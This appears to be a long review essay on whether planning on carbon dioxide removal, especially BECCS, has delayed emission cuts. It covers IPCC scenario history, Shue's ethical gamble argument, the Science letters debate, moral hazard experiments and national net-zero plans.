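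Beck and Mahony (2018), who study how scientific institutions work, explain in *The politics of anticipation* how carbon removal got from models into policy. They focus on the IPCC, which decided in 1990 that its reports would be relevant to policy but never prescribe it. They argue that this neutrality is hard to maintain when the subject is the future, because describing a pathway as consistent with a target gives politicians something to aim for, and a speculative idea can become a course of action that governments think is open to them. They call this a "world-making" power.

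The order of the work also made a difference. The IPCC's earlier scenarios started with a story about population, trade and industry, from which modellers calculated emissions. The scenarios that followed the 2007 meeting in Noordwijkerhout started with the amount of warming pollution in 2100, and modellers looked for an economy that would produce it, so a technology could enter a scenario because the 2100 level required it.

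At the meeting, Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving out the 2.6 scenario would be prescriptive, because scientists and politicians would then never consider that future. But including it was not neutral either, since it put a future with BECCS on a massive scale into the standard set. Beck and Mahony add in their review article, *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*, that IPCC assessments can bring some options into consideration while obscuring others. The 2.6 exercise is a fair example, because the organisers told the teams to avoid dramatic changes in diet.

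Dyke, Knorr and Watson (2021) argue in *Why Net Zero Policies Do More Harm than Good* that net zero has licensed a "burn now, pay later" approach, since a government can plan to reach it with smaller cuts and more removal. They write as insiders, since all three are environmental scientists and Robert Watson chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002. Wolfgang Knorr co-wrote a 2008 paper which pointed out that stabilising the climate would eventually require an artificial sink to balance the remaining emissions. The chapter says that the IPCC's projections then inflated this sink "out of proportions".

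The critics trace the habit to the 1990s, when the United States argued that carbon absorbed by its forests should count towards its obligations to limit fossil-fuel use. It largely got its way, although the Senate never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. This is better evidence for the critics' case than most of the history of the models, because negotiators used removal to reduce a real obligation.

Dyke and colleagues also say that scientists doubted the scenarios in private but kept quiet in public. They struggle to name any climate scientist who thought the Paris Agreement was feasible in 2015. Their evidence is personal communications from unnamed colleagues, so readers cannot check how common this view was. But some doubts were published. Lenzi cites a study by Vaughan and Gough in which experts judged the assumed growth in bioenergy probably unrealistic, but the growth in carbon capture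 realistic.

Beck and Mahony describe the assumptions about carbon removal as "quite openly acknowledged". But Anderson and Peters reported that policymakers and many academics did not understand how much removal the models assumed, and that climate policy discussions hardly mentioned it.

This is a problem for the critics, because officials who did not know about the removal cannot have postponed cuts in reliance on it. The effect must have been less direct, with officials hearing that 2°C was still achievable and seeing no emergency. Records or interviews could show what they knew. If they knew about the assumptions and chose the scenarios anyway, the third claim is wrong, but the moral charge against them is more serious. If they ignored the scenarios altogether, the models did little harm.

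### Who gains from delay and who bears a failure

Peters said in the University of Manchester's press release that removal is "extremely attractive" to fossil-fuel companies, which can continue production while later generations do the work. The philosopher Henry Shue has developed the moral objection most fully. His *Climate dreaming* (2017) compares relying on BECCS to a bet with a revolver. Someone offers you £750 to load one of its six chambers, spin the cylinder, hold the gun to a sleeping stranger's head and pull the trigger. You would probably win the money, but taking the bet would still be outrageous.

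Shue finds the same four features in both cases:

- One person may win, but a different person may lose.
- The person who runs the risk cannot receive the reward.
- The possible gain is fairly minor, while the possible loss is grave.
- The person at risk has not agreed to the bet, and the winner could never compensate them.

In the climate case, people alive now save some money and effort by postponing cuts. Future people, above all the poor, risk either a hotter climate or hunger, if BECCS takes the land and water that grow their food. Removing 12 billion tonnes of CO2 a year with BECCS could take 380 to 700 million hectares and 3% of the fresh water that people now use. If warming went far enough, they would need both the removal and the food. Shue thinks it is wrong to expose them to these risks even if the harm never happens.

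He adds that even if removal works, it cannot really give us more time to cut emissions, because some damage continues after the CO2 has gone. His main example is the Totten Glacier in East Antarctica, which holds back enough ice to raise the sea by at least 3.5 metres. Warm seawater is melting it from below. If its edge retreats over ground that slopes downwards inland, the water will follow and the melting may become unstoppable. No one claims that Totten has reached that point, which for Shue is the reason to hurry. He says people should act without waiting for a probability when scientists understand how a catastrophe would happen and can see the conditions for it building up, as long as prevention is not excessively expensive.

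### Does the argument rule out all reliance on removal?

Shue objects to promised removal replacing cuts that people could afford now. He does not object to research on removal, and writes that scientists "are not to be faulted for exploring all options".

Lack of consent cannot explain why some climate policies are more objectionable than others. People who will live in 2080 cannot consent to anything we do, including rapid cuts, which could harm them if the cuts kept countries poor. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid every climate policy. In his lecture *Gambling with Their Climate*, Shue accepts that every decision about cuts distributes risk between generations. He considers it especially objectionable to leave future people with unlimited risks when the present generation could have limited them without inordinate sacrifice.

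A government could strengthen the case for relying on removal by preparing extra emissions cuts in case the technology disappointed. Those cuts would stop further emissions but would not undo the ones it had already allowed, so the fallback helps most when the planned removal is small. Shue quotes Pete Smith and colleagues, who warned that a failure of large-scale removal "leaves us with no 'plan B'".

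Lenzi objects to the revolver comparison. The sleeper in Shue's example is safe until somebody picks up the gun, whereas future people are already in danger, and removal might be part of rescuing them. They would suffer less at 1.5°C of warming than at 2°C, and holding warming to 1.5°C requires more removal. Lenzi also mentions "wise overshooting", in which poor countries use the extra emissions to end extreme poverty. The people who gained would then not be the comfortable ones Shue has in mind.

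Lenzi compared the ethical concerns about carbon removal in three of the standard futures that modellers use. In a world that keeps developing on fossil fuels for most of the century, bioenergy becomes the main cause of cropland expansion after 2050, and the removal needed for 2°C is so large that he calls it an extremely dangerous bet. In a very unequal world, much of the land for energy crops is in poorer countries, a carbon price above $2,000 a tonne raises food prices sevenfold, and powerful elites can leave the risks to the poor. In a cooperative world that cuts emissions early, removal is smallest, meeting 2°C with land-based methods leaves 63 million more hectares of forest, and he found the ethical concerns relatively minimal. BECCS is available in all three worlds, and the biggest difference between them is how much mitigation governments postpone.

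The first two futures support Shue's argument, and the third suggests that it does not apply to every use of removal. Lenzi concluded that removal should be "contingent upon, and not a substitute for, ambitious mitigation now". That leaves room for using removal to balance residual emissions or to go beyond what cuts can achieve. Lenzi later argued, in *On the Permissibility (Or Otherwise) of Negative Emissions*, that removal could be part of a minimally just response. He points out that each warming limit has a moral drawback, because 1.5°C involves more risk from removal and 2°C involves more climate damage.

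Shue thinks the bet is unjust whatever the result, so proof that removal works would not refute his argument. The argument is more vulnerable on how much delaying cuts saves. Shue (2018), in *Mitigation gambles*, notes that clean energy was rapidly becoming competitive in developing countries such as India, which supports his view that people now give up little by cutting sooner. But in the models, pathways without removal were substantially more expensive. If avoiding removal would have cost poor people a great deal, then relying on it brought them more than a minor gain, and Shue's comparison fails on that point. Evidence that a few decades of overshoot did little lasting damage would also weaken his argument.

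Some of the unfairness would disappear if the people who gain from continued emissions also paid to prevent the harm. In a separate essay, Shue (2018) argues that large fossil-fuel companies that want to keep selling their products have a duty to ensure that CO2 is captured now. He considers this far safer than hoping for removal later.

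## The case for planning on removal

The best-known defenders of carbon removal do not defend postponing emission cuts. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group that assessed the scenarios for the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, told Carbon Brief (*In-depth*, 2016) that it was "irresponsible" to delay climate policy while the cost and public acceptance of removal were so uncertain. Defenders mostly object to Anderson and Peters's conclusion, drawn from the same uncertainty, that governments should plan as if removal will not work at scale.

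People defend planning on removal for different reasons, depending on their work. Modellers defend the scenarios as a way to explore the future. Researchers who develop removal want to keep it available as an option. Others argue that the world will need removal even if the scenarios misled everyone who used them.

### What modellers say they were doing

A scenario shows what would follow from its assumptions, so a modeller who includes BECCS is not forecasting that anybody will build the plants. *Negative emissions and international climate goals* (Hilaire, Minx and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 138 modelling studies and reported that modellers had described the risks of pathways that rely on removal and had warned policymakers against postponing cuts. Modellers had also published 2°C scenarios without explicit removal, in which emissions fall faster in the near term, so a government that distrusted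 removal could have found a pathway without it.

There were fewer options for 1.5°C, and in the model runs shown in Carbon Brief's *Guest post*, no model could meet that limit with any constraint on BECCS. The IPCC's 2018 special report, however, included 1.5°C pathways without BECCS, in which people used less energy and fewer materials and ate lower-emission food. Those pathways still removed a few hundred billion tonnes of CO2 over the century by other means. The need for some kind of removal was therefore a fairly robust result for 1.5°C, but the reliance on BECCS came partly from the options that earlier modellers had considered.

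Modellers also point out that their pathways rely mostly on cutting emissions. Peters, who co-wrote the critics' best-known article, gives the figures in *Controversies of carbon dioxide removal* (Anderson, Buck and colleagues, 2023), a debate among six experts. In the average scenario, CO2 emissions fall by more than 80% before the world reaches net zero, and removal covers the rest. Applied to 2026 emissions, that would leave less than 9 billion tonnes a year to remove. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that even the pathways with removal had lower emissions than countries had pledged. Pledges still fall well short of the pathway UNEP described in 2026, even though it includes removal too. A government cannot easily blame the scenarios for its delay when it is doing much less than they require.

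The critics complain about the pace of cuts, though, and the 80% figure is a poor measure of pace, because two pathways can both end with an 80% cut while one gets there a decade or more later. Van Vuuren gave a better measure when he said that global emissions would have to fall by 40–60% by 2050 with removal and by 60–70% without it. At the midpoints of these ranges, the world would still emit 50% of its starting amount in 2050 with removal and 35% without it. He warned that relying on removal could create a "lock-in", in which the world overshoots its carbon budget and then has no other way back.

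The modellers' last argument is that removal should be discussed openly rather than left out. Van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues (2017), in *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed*, wrote that unless governments took explicit decisions soon, they could no longer meet the Paris targets without removal. Failing to decide would therefore amount to choosing removal, and governments would do better to choose knowingly. In the same year Peters and Oliver Geden, a climate policy researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, urged countries to start negotiating who would do the removing. Climate Diplomacy's *Countries urged to start bargaining over negative emissions* reports that there had been little discussion of how to expand the technologies or who should lead.

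### Does this answer the charge that people misread the scenarios?

Modellers did not present their pathways as forecasts, and they are not to blame for every politician who treated them as forecasts. But they and the IPCC could have made the conditions much easier to find. According to Hilaire and colleagues, the Fifth Assessment Report did warn about the risks of removal, but its findings were hard to access because they were scattered over five chapters. The expert panel's conditions had already been dropped when the steering committee confirmed the 2.6 pathway in 2009.

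A more serious difficulty is that the scenarios can affect policy even if nobody mistakes them for forecasts. Peters says that countries support their pledges with the emission cuts that the IPCC reports, and those cuts assume large-scale removal. An official may know that a pathway depends on removal and still take "40–60% by 2050" as the standard to meet, without regard to that condition. If the IPCC relied less on removal, Peters argues, it would report larger near-term cuts and governments would have to adjust their policies.

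Geden, by contrast, argues that including removal hides the consequences of rising emissions rather than slowing emission cuts, and that it spares policymakers "the embarrassment of admitting" that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C. On this view, publishing scenarios without removal would have shown the 1.5°C target becoming impossible and forced governments to respond, a use that modellers tend to overlook.

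Modellers have also criticised their own methods. Hilaire and colleagues report early evidence that models would include substantially less removal if they counted climate damage as a cost instead of only finding the cheapest way to meet a fixed target. *A review of criticisms of integrated assessment models* (2019) concludes that the models remain critically important because they can represent many technologies and policies in one consistent framework, but that researchers should increasingly supplement them with other methods.

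### The letters in *Science*

In November 2016 *Science* printed *The promise of negative emissions*, a reply to Anderson and Peters by Lackner, Aines and colleagues, with 46 signatories. Klaus Lackner, the first signatory, works on direct air capture at Arizona State University, but the others included the economist Scott Barrett and the geochemist Wallace Broecker, so not all of them had a technology to develop. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to* (2016) reprints the letter with Anderson and Peters's answer.

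Lackner and colleagues objected above all to the word "gamble". They feared it would sideline removal and so deprive climate policy of potentially important options. They wrote that the remaining carbon budget was so small that the world would almost certainly pass 1.5°C. If the goal is to return CO2 to 350 parts per million, the budget might already be negative, in which case emission cuts alone could not be enough.

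They also denied that removal had caused any delay, and said Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that it had. Countries fail to cut emissions because of free riding, in which each country hopes to benefit from other countries' cuts without paying for its own. Taking removal away would not make cooperation easier. Free riding might even be less of a problem for removal, which requires people to spend money but not to change their behaviour.

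The free-riding explanation is plausible, but the claim about removal is weak. A country that builds wind farms gets electricity as well as a small share of the climate benefit. Direct air capture brings only that share, so a country has more reason to leave it to others. Two of the experts who wrote to Carbon Brief thought large-scale removal would need strong public policy. David MacKay, a former chief scientific adviser at Britain's energy department, estimated that by 2100 people would have to bury about five times as much CO2 each year, by mass, as the oil industry extracted. He thought this technically possible, but only if many governments agreed on a mechanism such as a global carbon price. Joeri Rogelj of IIASA said that large-scale deployment never seemed realistic unless governments penalised CO2 emissions. Removal would need much the same cooperation as emission cuts.

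Lackner and colleagues compared carbon removal to throwing a life preserver to a drowning person. They argued that it might not save the person, but that throwing it is not a high-stakes gamble and is better than not throwing it. Anderson and Peters replied that relying on removal is like knowingly letting someone jump into a raging torrent and telling them that a technology nobody has developed yet may be able to save them.

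The life preserver comparison fits the CO2 that people have already emitted, which emissions cuts cannot remove, and the torrent comparison fits emissions that governments could still prevent. The life preserver comparison has become more apt since 2016 because cumulative emissions have grown, but each year's avoidable emissions are still like another jump into the torrent.

The two sides agreed on more than their comparisons suggest. Anderson and Peters repeated that they supported research on removal and potentially its deployment, and said that if it succeeded, the world could aim for a lower temperature. Lackner and colleagues had asked whether removal had made countries cut emissions more slowly. Anderson and Peters answered that the scenarios without removal required much more ambitious mitigation, and that the gap between pledges and targets would look much larger if UNEP left removal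 out. This shows that emissions can fall more slowly in scenarios that include removal, but neither letter contained evidence that removal had or had not slowed countries' actual cuts.

Some developers of carbon removal were cautious about BECCS, the technology in the scenarios. David Keith, who had studied biomass with carbon capture in 2000, told Carbon Brief that he doubted BECCS made environmental sense beyond narrow uses of waste plant matter. He preferred direct air capture, which he noted he had founded a company to develop, and enhanced weathering. But he said both needed much more research before anyone could meaningfully assess their cost. Keith's position supports spending on removal now, but gives little support to putting a large figure for future removal into a national plan.

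### Why the world may need removal anyway

The argument that removal is necessary starts with residual emissions, which removal must balance at net zero. Eve Tamme, a climate policy adviser who took part in the 2023 debate, gives estimates of the removal needed by 2050 that range from a low of 1.5 to 3 billion tonnes a year to a high of 10 billion. Holly Jean Buck, who studies public engagement with climate technologies, notes that even scenarios with very low energy demand need some removal. Anderson partly agrees. He thinks that removal, if it works, will have to make up for the methane and nitrous oxide that farming cannot avoid, but should not offset any fossil fuel emissions.

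Almost everyone in the debate therefore accepts that some removal is necessary, but the amount depends on which emissions count as residual. Peters calls the definition of "hard-to-abate" emissions "a slippery slope". Any industry that persuades a government that its emissions are too hard to eliminate adds to the removal needed.

A stronger argument comes from uncertainty about the climate. Scientists know only roughly how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes, and governments will learn the answer only over time. If the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, a world that cut its emissions exactly as planned would still end up too warm. Cutting CO2 emissions faster could not cool it, because bringing them to zero only stops the warming. Lower methane emissions would cool it a little, but otherwise the world could bring the temperature down only by removing CO2.

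Ganti, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *Fair carbon removal obligations under climate response uncertainty*, calculated how much removal this would take. They took 95 pathways from the IPCC's most ambitious group, which have at least an even chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 1.5°C. They ran each pathway through a simple climate model 600 times, varying the settings across the range of plausible responses to emissions, for 57,000 cases in total. In each case that was still above 1.5°C in 2100, they increased novel removal after the date of net zero until warming that year was no more than 1.5°C.

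The pathways already included a median of 532 billion tonnes of removal between net zero and 2100. A 90% chance of being back at 1.5°C in 2100 required a median of 625 billion tonnes more, with the middle half of the results between 323 and 787 billion. Ganti and colleagues call this extra amount preventive removal, a term from *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* by Schleussner and colleagues (2024). Spread evenly over 50 years, 625 billion tonnes would be 12.5 billion a year, more than five times what people remove today.

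This is close to Obersteiner's 2001 idea, which Ganti and colleagues cite as a forerunner, that society would build removal capacity it might never use. Ganti and colleagues argue that building it is a matter of fairness between generations, because people living after net zero will inherit the warming and should have the tools to reduce it. They would also make the largest emitters responsible for most of the preventive removal. In one illustrative allocation, North America's share is 13 tonnes per person every year from 2020 to 2100, compared with the roughly 14 tonnes the average American emitted in 2022.

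The calculation assumes that people will always want to return to 1.5°C by 2100. A 90% chance is also a high standard, and a society that accepted less certainty would need less removal. Finally, the calculation starts from pathways in which emissions fall steeply in the 2020s, which has not happened.

### A hedge that leaves less for overshoot

Ganti and colleagues use these results to argue against the way most scenarios use removal, and their numbers make relying on it look worse. The median total for planned and preventive removal combined is 1,182 billion tonnes, or about 27 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. In 2016 Geden found it hard to imagine the world removing even 600 to 800 billion tonnes this century, given the social and political obstacles. Ganti and colleagues also note that other researchers already doubt whether the amounts in existing scenarios are sustainable.

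If the total that people can remove is limited, a tonne that a government has already counted on to balance avoidable emissions is not available to respond to a climate that turns out worse than expected. Ganti and colleagues therefore want governments to reserve removal for prevention as far as possible, rather than use it to make up for weak near-term cuts. Schleussner, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues also warned in 2024 against being confident that the world can pass 1.5°C and safely return.

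Cutting more now also makes the hedge smaller. Ganti and colleagues compared three pathways with similar amounts of removal in their original form. The one designed around several development goals needed 482 billion tonnes of removal in total, including the preventive part. A pathway built on renewable power, which left more residual emissions, needed 888 billion. A third, based on low energy demand, needed 784 billion. It had slightly lower residual CO2 and nitrous oxide than the first but nearly twice as much methane in 2100.

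"Planning on removal" can therefore mean two things. A government can plan to have removal available, by funding research, building plants and preparing storage sites. It can also plan to depend on removal, by allowing more emissions now because it expects to remove carbon later. The argument that removal is necessary strongly supports the first kind of planning but weighs against the second, except for emissions that cannot be eliminated.

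### Is "moral hazard" the wrong concept?

Some defenders think the critics have misdescribed the psychology. Moral hazard in insurance needs two parties, because the insurer pays for the customer's carelessness. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, point out that many supposed examples involve only one. A driver who fastens a seat belt and then drives faster, for instance, makes both decisions. Wagner and Zizzamia prefer to call this risk compensation. They also mention "risk-response feedback", a term Jebari and colleagues proposed in 2021 to describe a change in how people respond to a risk without implying that anyone is behaving badly.

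The term "moral hazard" assumes that learning about a drastic technology makes people less keen to cut emissions. Wagner and Zizzamia describe an inverse moral hazard, in which it makes them keener. People might decide that the technology would not work, find it crazy or immoral, or conclude that the climate problem must be serious if scientists are considering such things. Wagner and Zizzamia also complain that moral hazard arguments are too adaptable to guide policy. People have used them against welfare payments, and one writer has used them against environmentalists, claiming that the real moral hazard is the faith that cutting emissions alone can keep warming within 2°C.

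Most of this concerns solar geoengineering, another name for solar radiation management, and Wagner and Zizzamia say their argument applies less strongly to removal. Planting forests is unlikely to alarm people into cutting their own emissions. Risk compensation also fits the climate case badly in one respect. A driver who speeds risks at least their own life, but the people who emit more in 2030 are mostly not the people who will suffer if removal fails in 2080. Although there is no insurer, other people bear the risk, which is why Shue objected.

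Drivers who go faster because they wear seat belts may still be safer overall. Similarly, expecting removal could weaken emission cuts and still leave the climate better off, provided the extra emissions are smaller than the removal eventually delivered. Suppose governments promise to remove 500 billion tonnes of CO2 and emit an extra 100 billion because of the promise. Total CO2 ends up lower if they deliver more than a fifth of the promised removal. If they emit an extra 400 billion, they must deliver more than four-fifths.

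In a model with a fixed carbon budget, planned removal fully displaces emission cuts, so any shortfall in removal makes the world warmer. Nobody knows how much planned removal displaces in reality, and survey experiments on how people react to removal give only partial evidence. The calculation also leaves out the damage done while the extra CO2 is in the air, and who suffers it.

### Where the two sides agree and where they part

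Anderson said in 2023 that when climate scientists talk privately "over a coffee or a pint", many of their disagreements quickly come down to scale and timing. Published work largely supports this. Both sides want steep emission cuts immediately, public funding for removal research, and disclosure of how much removal each target assumes. Both expect land, energy and storage to limit how much people can remove. Not everyone in the wider debate agrees. Lili Fuhr of the Center for International Environmental Law supports restoring forests, soils and oceans but calls technological removal a dangerous distraction that serves big polluters.

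Anderson and van Vuuren disagree about how much removal to count on when setting today's emissions cuts. Anderson would count on none at large scale. Van Vuuren proposed reduction strategies that would, as far as possible, still work without much removal, together with an international demonstration programme whose results governments would use to adjust their plans. In practice, van Vuuren's proposal is close to Anderson's rule, and much closer than the scenarios are. They still differ on how much extra a government should pay now to protect against removal failing.

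They also disagree about whether the removal assumed in models has slowed actual emissions cuts. Peters says it deters cuts, though the size of the effect is difficult to quantify. Geden says it has not slowed them. Buck thinks few policymakers know about removal, and that the main obstacle to cuts is governments' close ties to fossil fuels around the world.

Finally, they disagree about the 1.5°C limit. Many defenders think giving up on removal means giving up on that limit and accepting more harm to the people most exposed to warming. Anderson blames the assumption of planetary-scale removal for derailing efforts to meet both Paris limits, because it let governments keep promising to do so while emissions stayed high.

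## Did expected removal delay emission cuts?

Peters and Geden disagree about whether promised removal has slowed emission cuts. To settle this, a researcher would have to show what governments and companies would have done without those promises. Slow cuts alongside growing promises don't show that the promises were the cause, because governments had other reasons to delay. Emissions had already risen for decades before modellers took up BECCS around 2005.

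Researchers normally estimate what would have happened otherwise, called the counterfactual, from a comparison group, such as patients who did not take a drug. Climate policy has almost no such group, because most low-warming scenarios already included removal by 2014, and all governments received the same reports. Comparing governments that count heavily on removal with those that do not could also mislead. A government with a large coal industry has a reason both to cut emissions slowly and to welcome removal, so slow cuts and large promises of removal would appear together even if the promises changed nothing.

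Researchers have therefore approached the question indirectly. Some have calculated how large the effect could be, some have run experiments on public opinion, and others have checked how much removal governments' plans include.

### How large the effect could be

A calculation published in 2020 estimates how many more tonnes of CO2 than planned could end up in the air through three routes involving removal. One is substitution followed by failure, in which a government plans to remove a tonne of CO2 instead of cutting one, and then the removal does not happen or the stored carbon escapes. Another is rebound, in which removal itself causes emissions. For example, companies can pump captured CO2 into old oil fields to force out more oil, and farmers can clear forest to grow energy crops.

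The third route is imagined offsets, in which people skip an emissions cut because they assume somebody will remove the CO2 later, although nobody has planned to. Suppose volunteers plant trees that should take up 100 tonnes of CO2. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees might each feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes, but the trees can offset the extra emissions of at most one of them.

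The table gives the results, converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of CO2.

| Route | What the calculation assumes | Extra CO2 by 2100, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 70% of the removal in 1.5°C scenarios replaces cuts, and all of it fails | 180–840 |
| Rebounds | Captured CO2 brings up extra oil, and energy crops cause land clearing | 90–490 |
| Imagined offsets | Nobody makes the remaining cuts that cost more than $100 a tonne | 670–1,090 |
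| All three | | 1,360–2,000 |

The first figure starts from the 260 to 1,030 billion tonnes of removal in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios with little or no overshoot. The upper end uses a later comparison of models that included direct air capture, with removal of up to 1,200 billion tonnes. The 70% comes partly from studies that ran the same model with and without removal, and partly from comparing scenarios with extremely ambitious cuts to ordinary ones. The second comparison alone gives shares between 35% and 84%. The calculation then assumes that no removal ever arrives, an assumption justified by comparison with fusion power, which researchers have been promising for decades.

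Most of the rebound figure comes from oil. Storing 300 kg of CO2 in an old field can bring up a barrel of oil that releases 430 to 570 kg, so each barrel may add as much as 270 kg to the air. The world's old fields could yield up to about 1,070 billion barrels this way, which would add about 290 billion tonnes of CO2. This assumes that none of this oil would replace oil produced elsewhere.

The third figure is the largest and has the least evidence behind it. IPCC estimates from 2007 implied that about half of the necessary cuts, or 1,990 billion tonnes, would cost more than $100 a tonne. Advocates often suggest that removal could cost less than that. The calculation subtracts the emissions that the carbon budget still allows and the CO2 that removal would take out, and assumes that nobody makes the remaining cuts. But nobody has observed governments abandoning cuts on this scale because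 they expected cheap removal. Solar power has also become far cheaper since 2007, so the share of cuts that cost more than $100 a tonne is probably smaller now.

The combined range is narrower than one would expect from the separate figures, because when removal openly replaces more cuts, fewer are left for people to abandon. The upper end still seems to count some cuts twice, because it takes the first figure from scenarios with 1,200 billion tonnes of removal and the third from scenarios with 1,030 billion. Using 1,200 billion for both would lower the maximum to about 1,830 billion tonnes.

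At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the combined range would cause 0.6 to 0.9°C of extra warming. The calculation's highest result, 1.4°C, requires the largest tonnage and warming of 0.70°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, which is above the likely range.

The calculation was meant as a worst case, and it is a plausible one. A government that skips cuts in 2030 cannot go back and make them if removal fails in 2060, so it has good reason to know how bad the result could be. But the calculation does not measure anything that has happened, and it omits ways removal could help with cuts, such as by making carbon capture cheaper for factories. It also isn't a strict upper limit, since higher emissions without climate policy would leave more cuts to abandon.

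Rebounds happen only when companies build removal plants, so they have little to do with what people expect. Excluding rebounds, the range is 1,270 to 1,510 billion tonnes, or about 0.6 to 0.7°C. Imagined offsets make up 44% to 86% of that, so the size of the risk depends heavily on whether hearing about removal makes people less willing to cut emissions.

### What people think after reading about removal

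Psychologists from the universities of Chicago and Michigan tested this in an online experiment with 984 American adults, published in 2017. Participants read about carbon removal in general, BECCS, direct air capture or reforestation, or were in a comparison group. They then said how strongly they supported policies to cut emissions.

In a study reported by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, people who read about carbon removal in general, or specifically about BECCS or direct air capture, saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat supported climate policies less. This indirect effect was stronger among conservatives than among liberals. In some cases, reading about removal also increased support directly, which partly offset the indirect effect. Reading about reforestation had no indirect effect and directly increased support among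 conservatives. These results were more complicated than EPIC's summary, which said the study had found that knowing about removal could pose a risk to emission cuts.

The indirect effect is weaker evidence than a plain difference between groups, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read but not how threatened they felt. People who worry less about the climate may support climate policy less for other reasons, such as their politics. The experiment was also fairly small for its purpose. Five equal groups would have had just under 200 people each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Smaller effects would often have gone unnoticed.

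The same researchers returned to the question with two experiments in *Moral hazard or not* (2022). One added a message about removal to a national survey on energy and the environment. The other used four groups to test information about removal and about the effects of climate change, such as heat waves and flooding, separately and together. According to a summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), the experiments showed very small or null effects, depending on the design. Sol Hart, one of the researchers, concluded that people who communicate with the public "shouldn't be overly concerned" about weakening support for emission cuts.

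Surveys of this kind record what people say, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. A much larger experiment on Facebook measured what people did, showing about 340,000 of them messages from a large American environmental charity about removal, solar geoengineering, or climate change in the usual terms. Mentioning removal or solar geoengineering made people neither more nor less willing to support the charity, except when the messengers or wording were extreme. Its size makes this the strongest null result, although supporting a charity is not the same as supporting a carbon tax.

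More recent studies have added little to this evidence. *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods* (Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people before and after a six-week online course on removal. Participants said they had learned a great deal, and their average familiarity with removal rose from 3.5 to 6.1, but their support for emission cuts did not change significantly. However, the researchers could match only 29 people's answers from before and after the course, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about half a standard deviation. Participants had also chosen to take the course, and their support for emission cuts was already high, averaging 5.9.

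Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, studied the reverse problem, whether worries about moral hazard make people reject removal. They described direct air capture to 2,891 Americans in different ways, for example as essential or as dependent on how much countries cut emissions. The wording only weakly affected support. People who worried more about climate change supported direct air capture more, but they were also more likely to expect it to prolong the use of fossil fuels. All participants read about direct air capture, so the experiment cannot show whether learning about it reduces support for emission cuts.

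Researchers increasingly study how the public wants governments to carry out carbon removal. In *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, Scott-Buechler (2026) surveyed 1,488 American adults about removal policy, including the role of fossil-fuel companies and whether people saw a moral hazard. *Public support for novel carbon removal hinges on procedural and distributive fairness* reports that 10,852 people in experiments across six countries favoured projects that shared benefits and were open to public scrutiny. Such studies can help a government design a removal programme, but they do not show whether the programme would lead to smaller emission cuts.

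Sloot and Bostrom reasonably say that earlier studies have not consistently shown a moral hazard. There is also much more argument than evidence of any kind. A 2020 review found 33 papers on the moral hazard objection to geoengineering, but few researchers had tested it.

The experiments suggest that any large effect would not come mainly through public opinion. In the 2020 calculation, people abandon 17% to 27% of all necessary cuts because of imagined offsets, and nothing in the experiments suggests that voters who read a page about direct air capture would want to give up cuts on that scale. But the experiments did not test the ministers, civil servants and company directors who decide how fast to cut emissions. Some of them have worked with removal figures for years, and they might respond quite differently from a member of the public who has just heard of the idea.

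### What governments have planned

The climate strategies that countries submit to the United Nations are the best record of what officials expect. Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of states’ dependence on carbon dioxide removal*, reviewed the plans of 71 countries, including the 15 largest emitters, as they stood in May 2024. Sixteen countries relied on BECCS, but only nine of them gave a figure for how much they would need at net zero. Twelve relied on direct air capture, and only five of them gave a figure. Many countries also relied on forests and soils. Twenty-one countries with net-zero targets did not estimate their residual emissions, so the amount of removal their targets require is unknown.

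Britain expects to have 75 to 81 million tonnes of residual emissions in 2050, and to balance them with 52 to 58 million tonnes of removal from BECCS and 18 to 29 million from direct air capture. It would import roughly half of the plant matter for BECCS. In a single Canadian scenario, direct air capture ranges from zero to 133 million tonnes. Australia's modelling defers dealing with 94 million tonnes of net emissions, leaving them to "further technology developments".

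Plans that rely on conventional removal can be just as uncertain. German law requires the country's land and forests to absorb 40 million tonnes a year by 2045. Between 2020 and 2022 they released 4.3 million tonnes a year, and a 2023 government draft projected that existing policies would achieve only 15 million tonnes of removal by 2050.

These plans show that governments are counting on removal, but not that they would have cut emissions more without it. Finland's strategy comes closest to a comparison because it describes two routes to its target. One uses substantial BECCS, and the other uses only conventional removal and therefore needs "extremely stringent emission-reduction measures across all sectors". So removal replaces cuts in Finland's planning. But without BECCS, the government might have set a later date or a weaker target instead of choosing the stringent measures. In that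 case, the promise of removal would have made the target more ambitious without making the cuts any smaller.

Countries can also depend on removal without saying so. For each country with a net-zero target, Stuart-Smith and colleagues calculated how warm the world would get if every country emitted as much per person from 1990 onward as that country plans to. For almost all the high emitters, the result was above 1.5°C. Returning to 1.5°C would then require net removal, but only ten countries have a net removal target. They also cite Climate Action Tracker, which assesses national climate plans and found in 2023 that most states were on course to exceed an equitable share of the remaining carbon budget.

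Stuart-Smith and colleagues take this to mean that governments have accepted overshoot. But a government can exceed its share without considering removal, so this implied dependence on removal is weaker evidence of mitigation deterrence than a BECCS figure in an official plan.

Depending on carbon removal is risky, whatever the reason for relying on it. Stuart-Smith and colleagues took 97 of the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios and reduced the removal in each by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. All 97 ended the century below 1.5°C when the removal was delivered in full, but some missed at every level of reduction, and more missed as the reductions grew.

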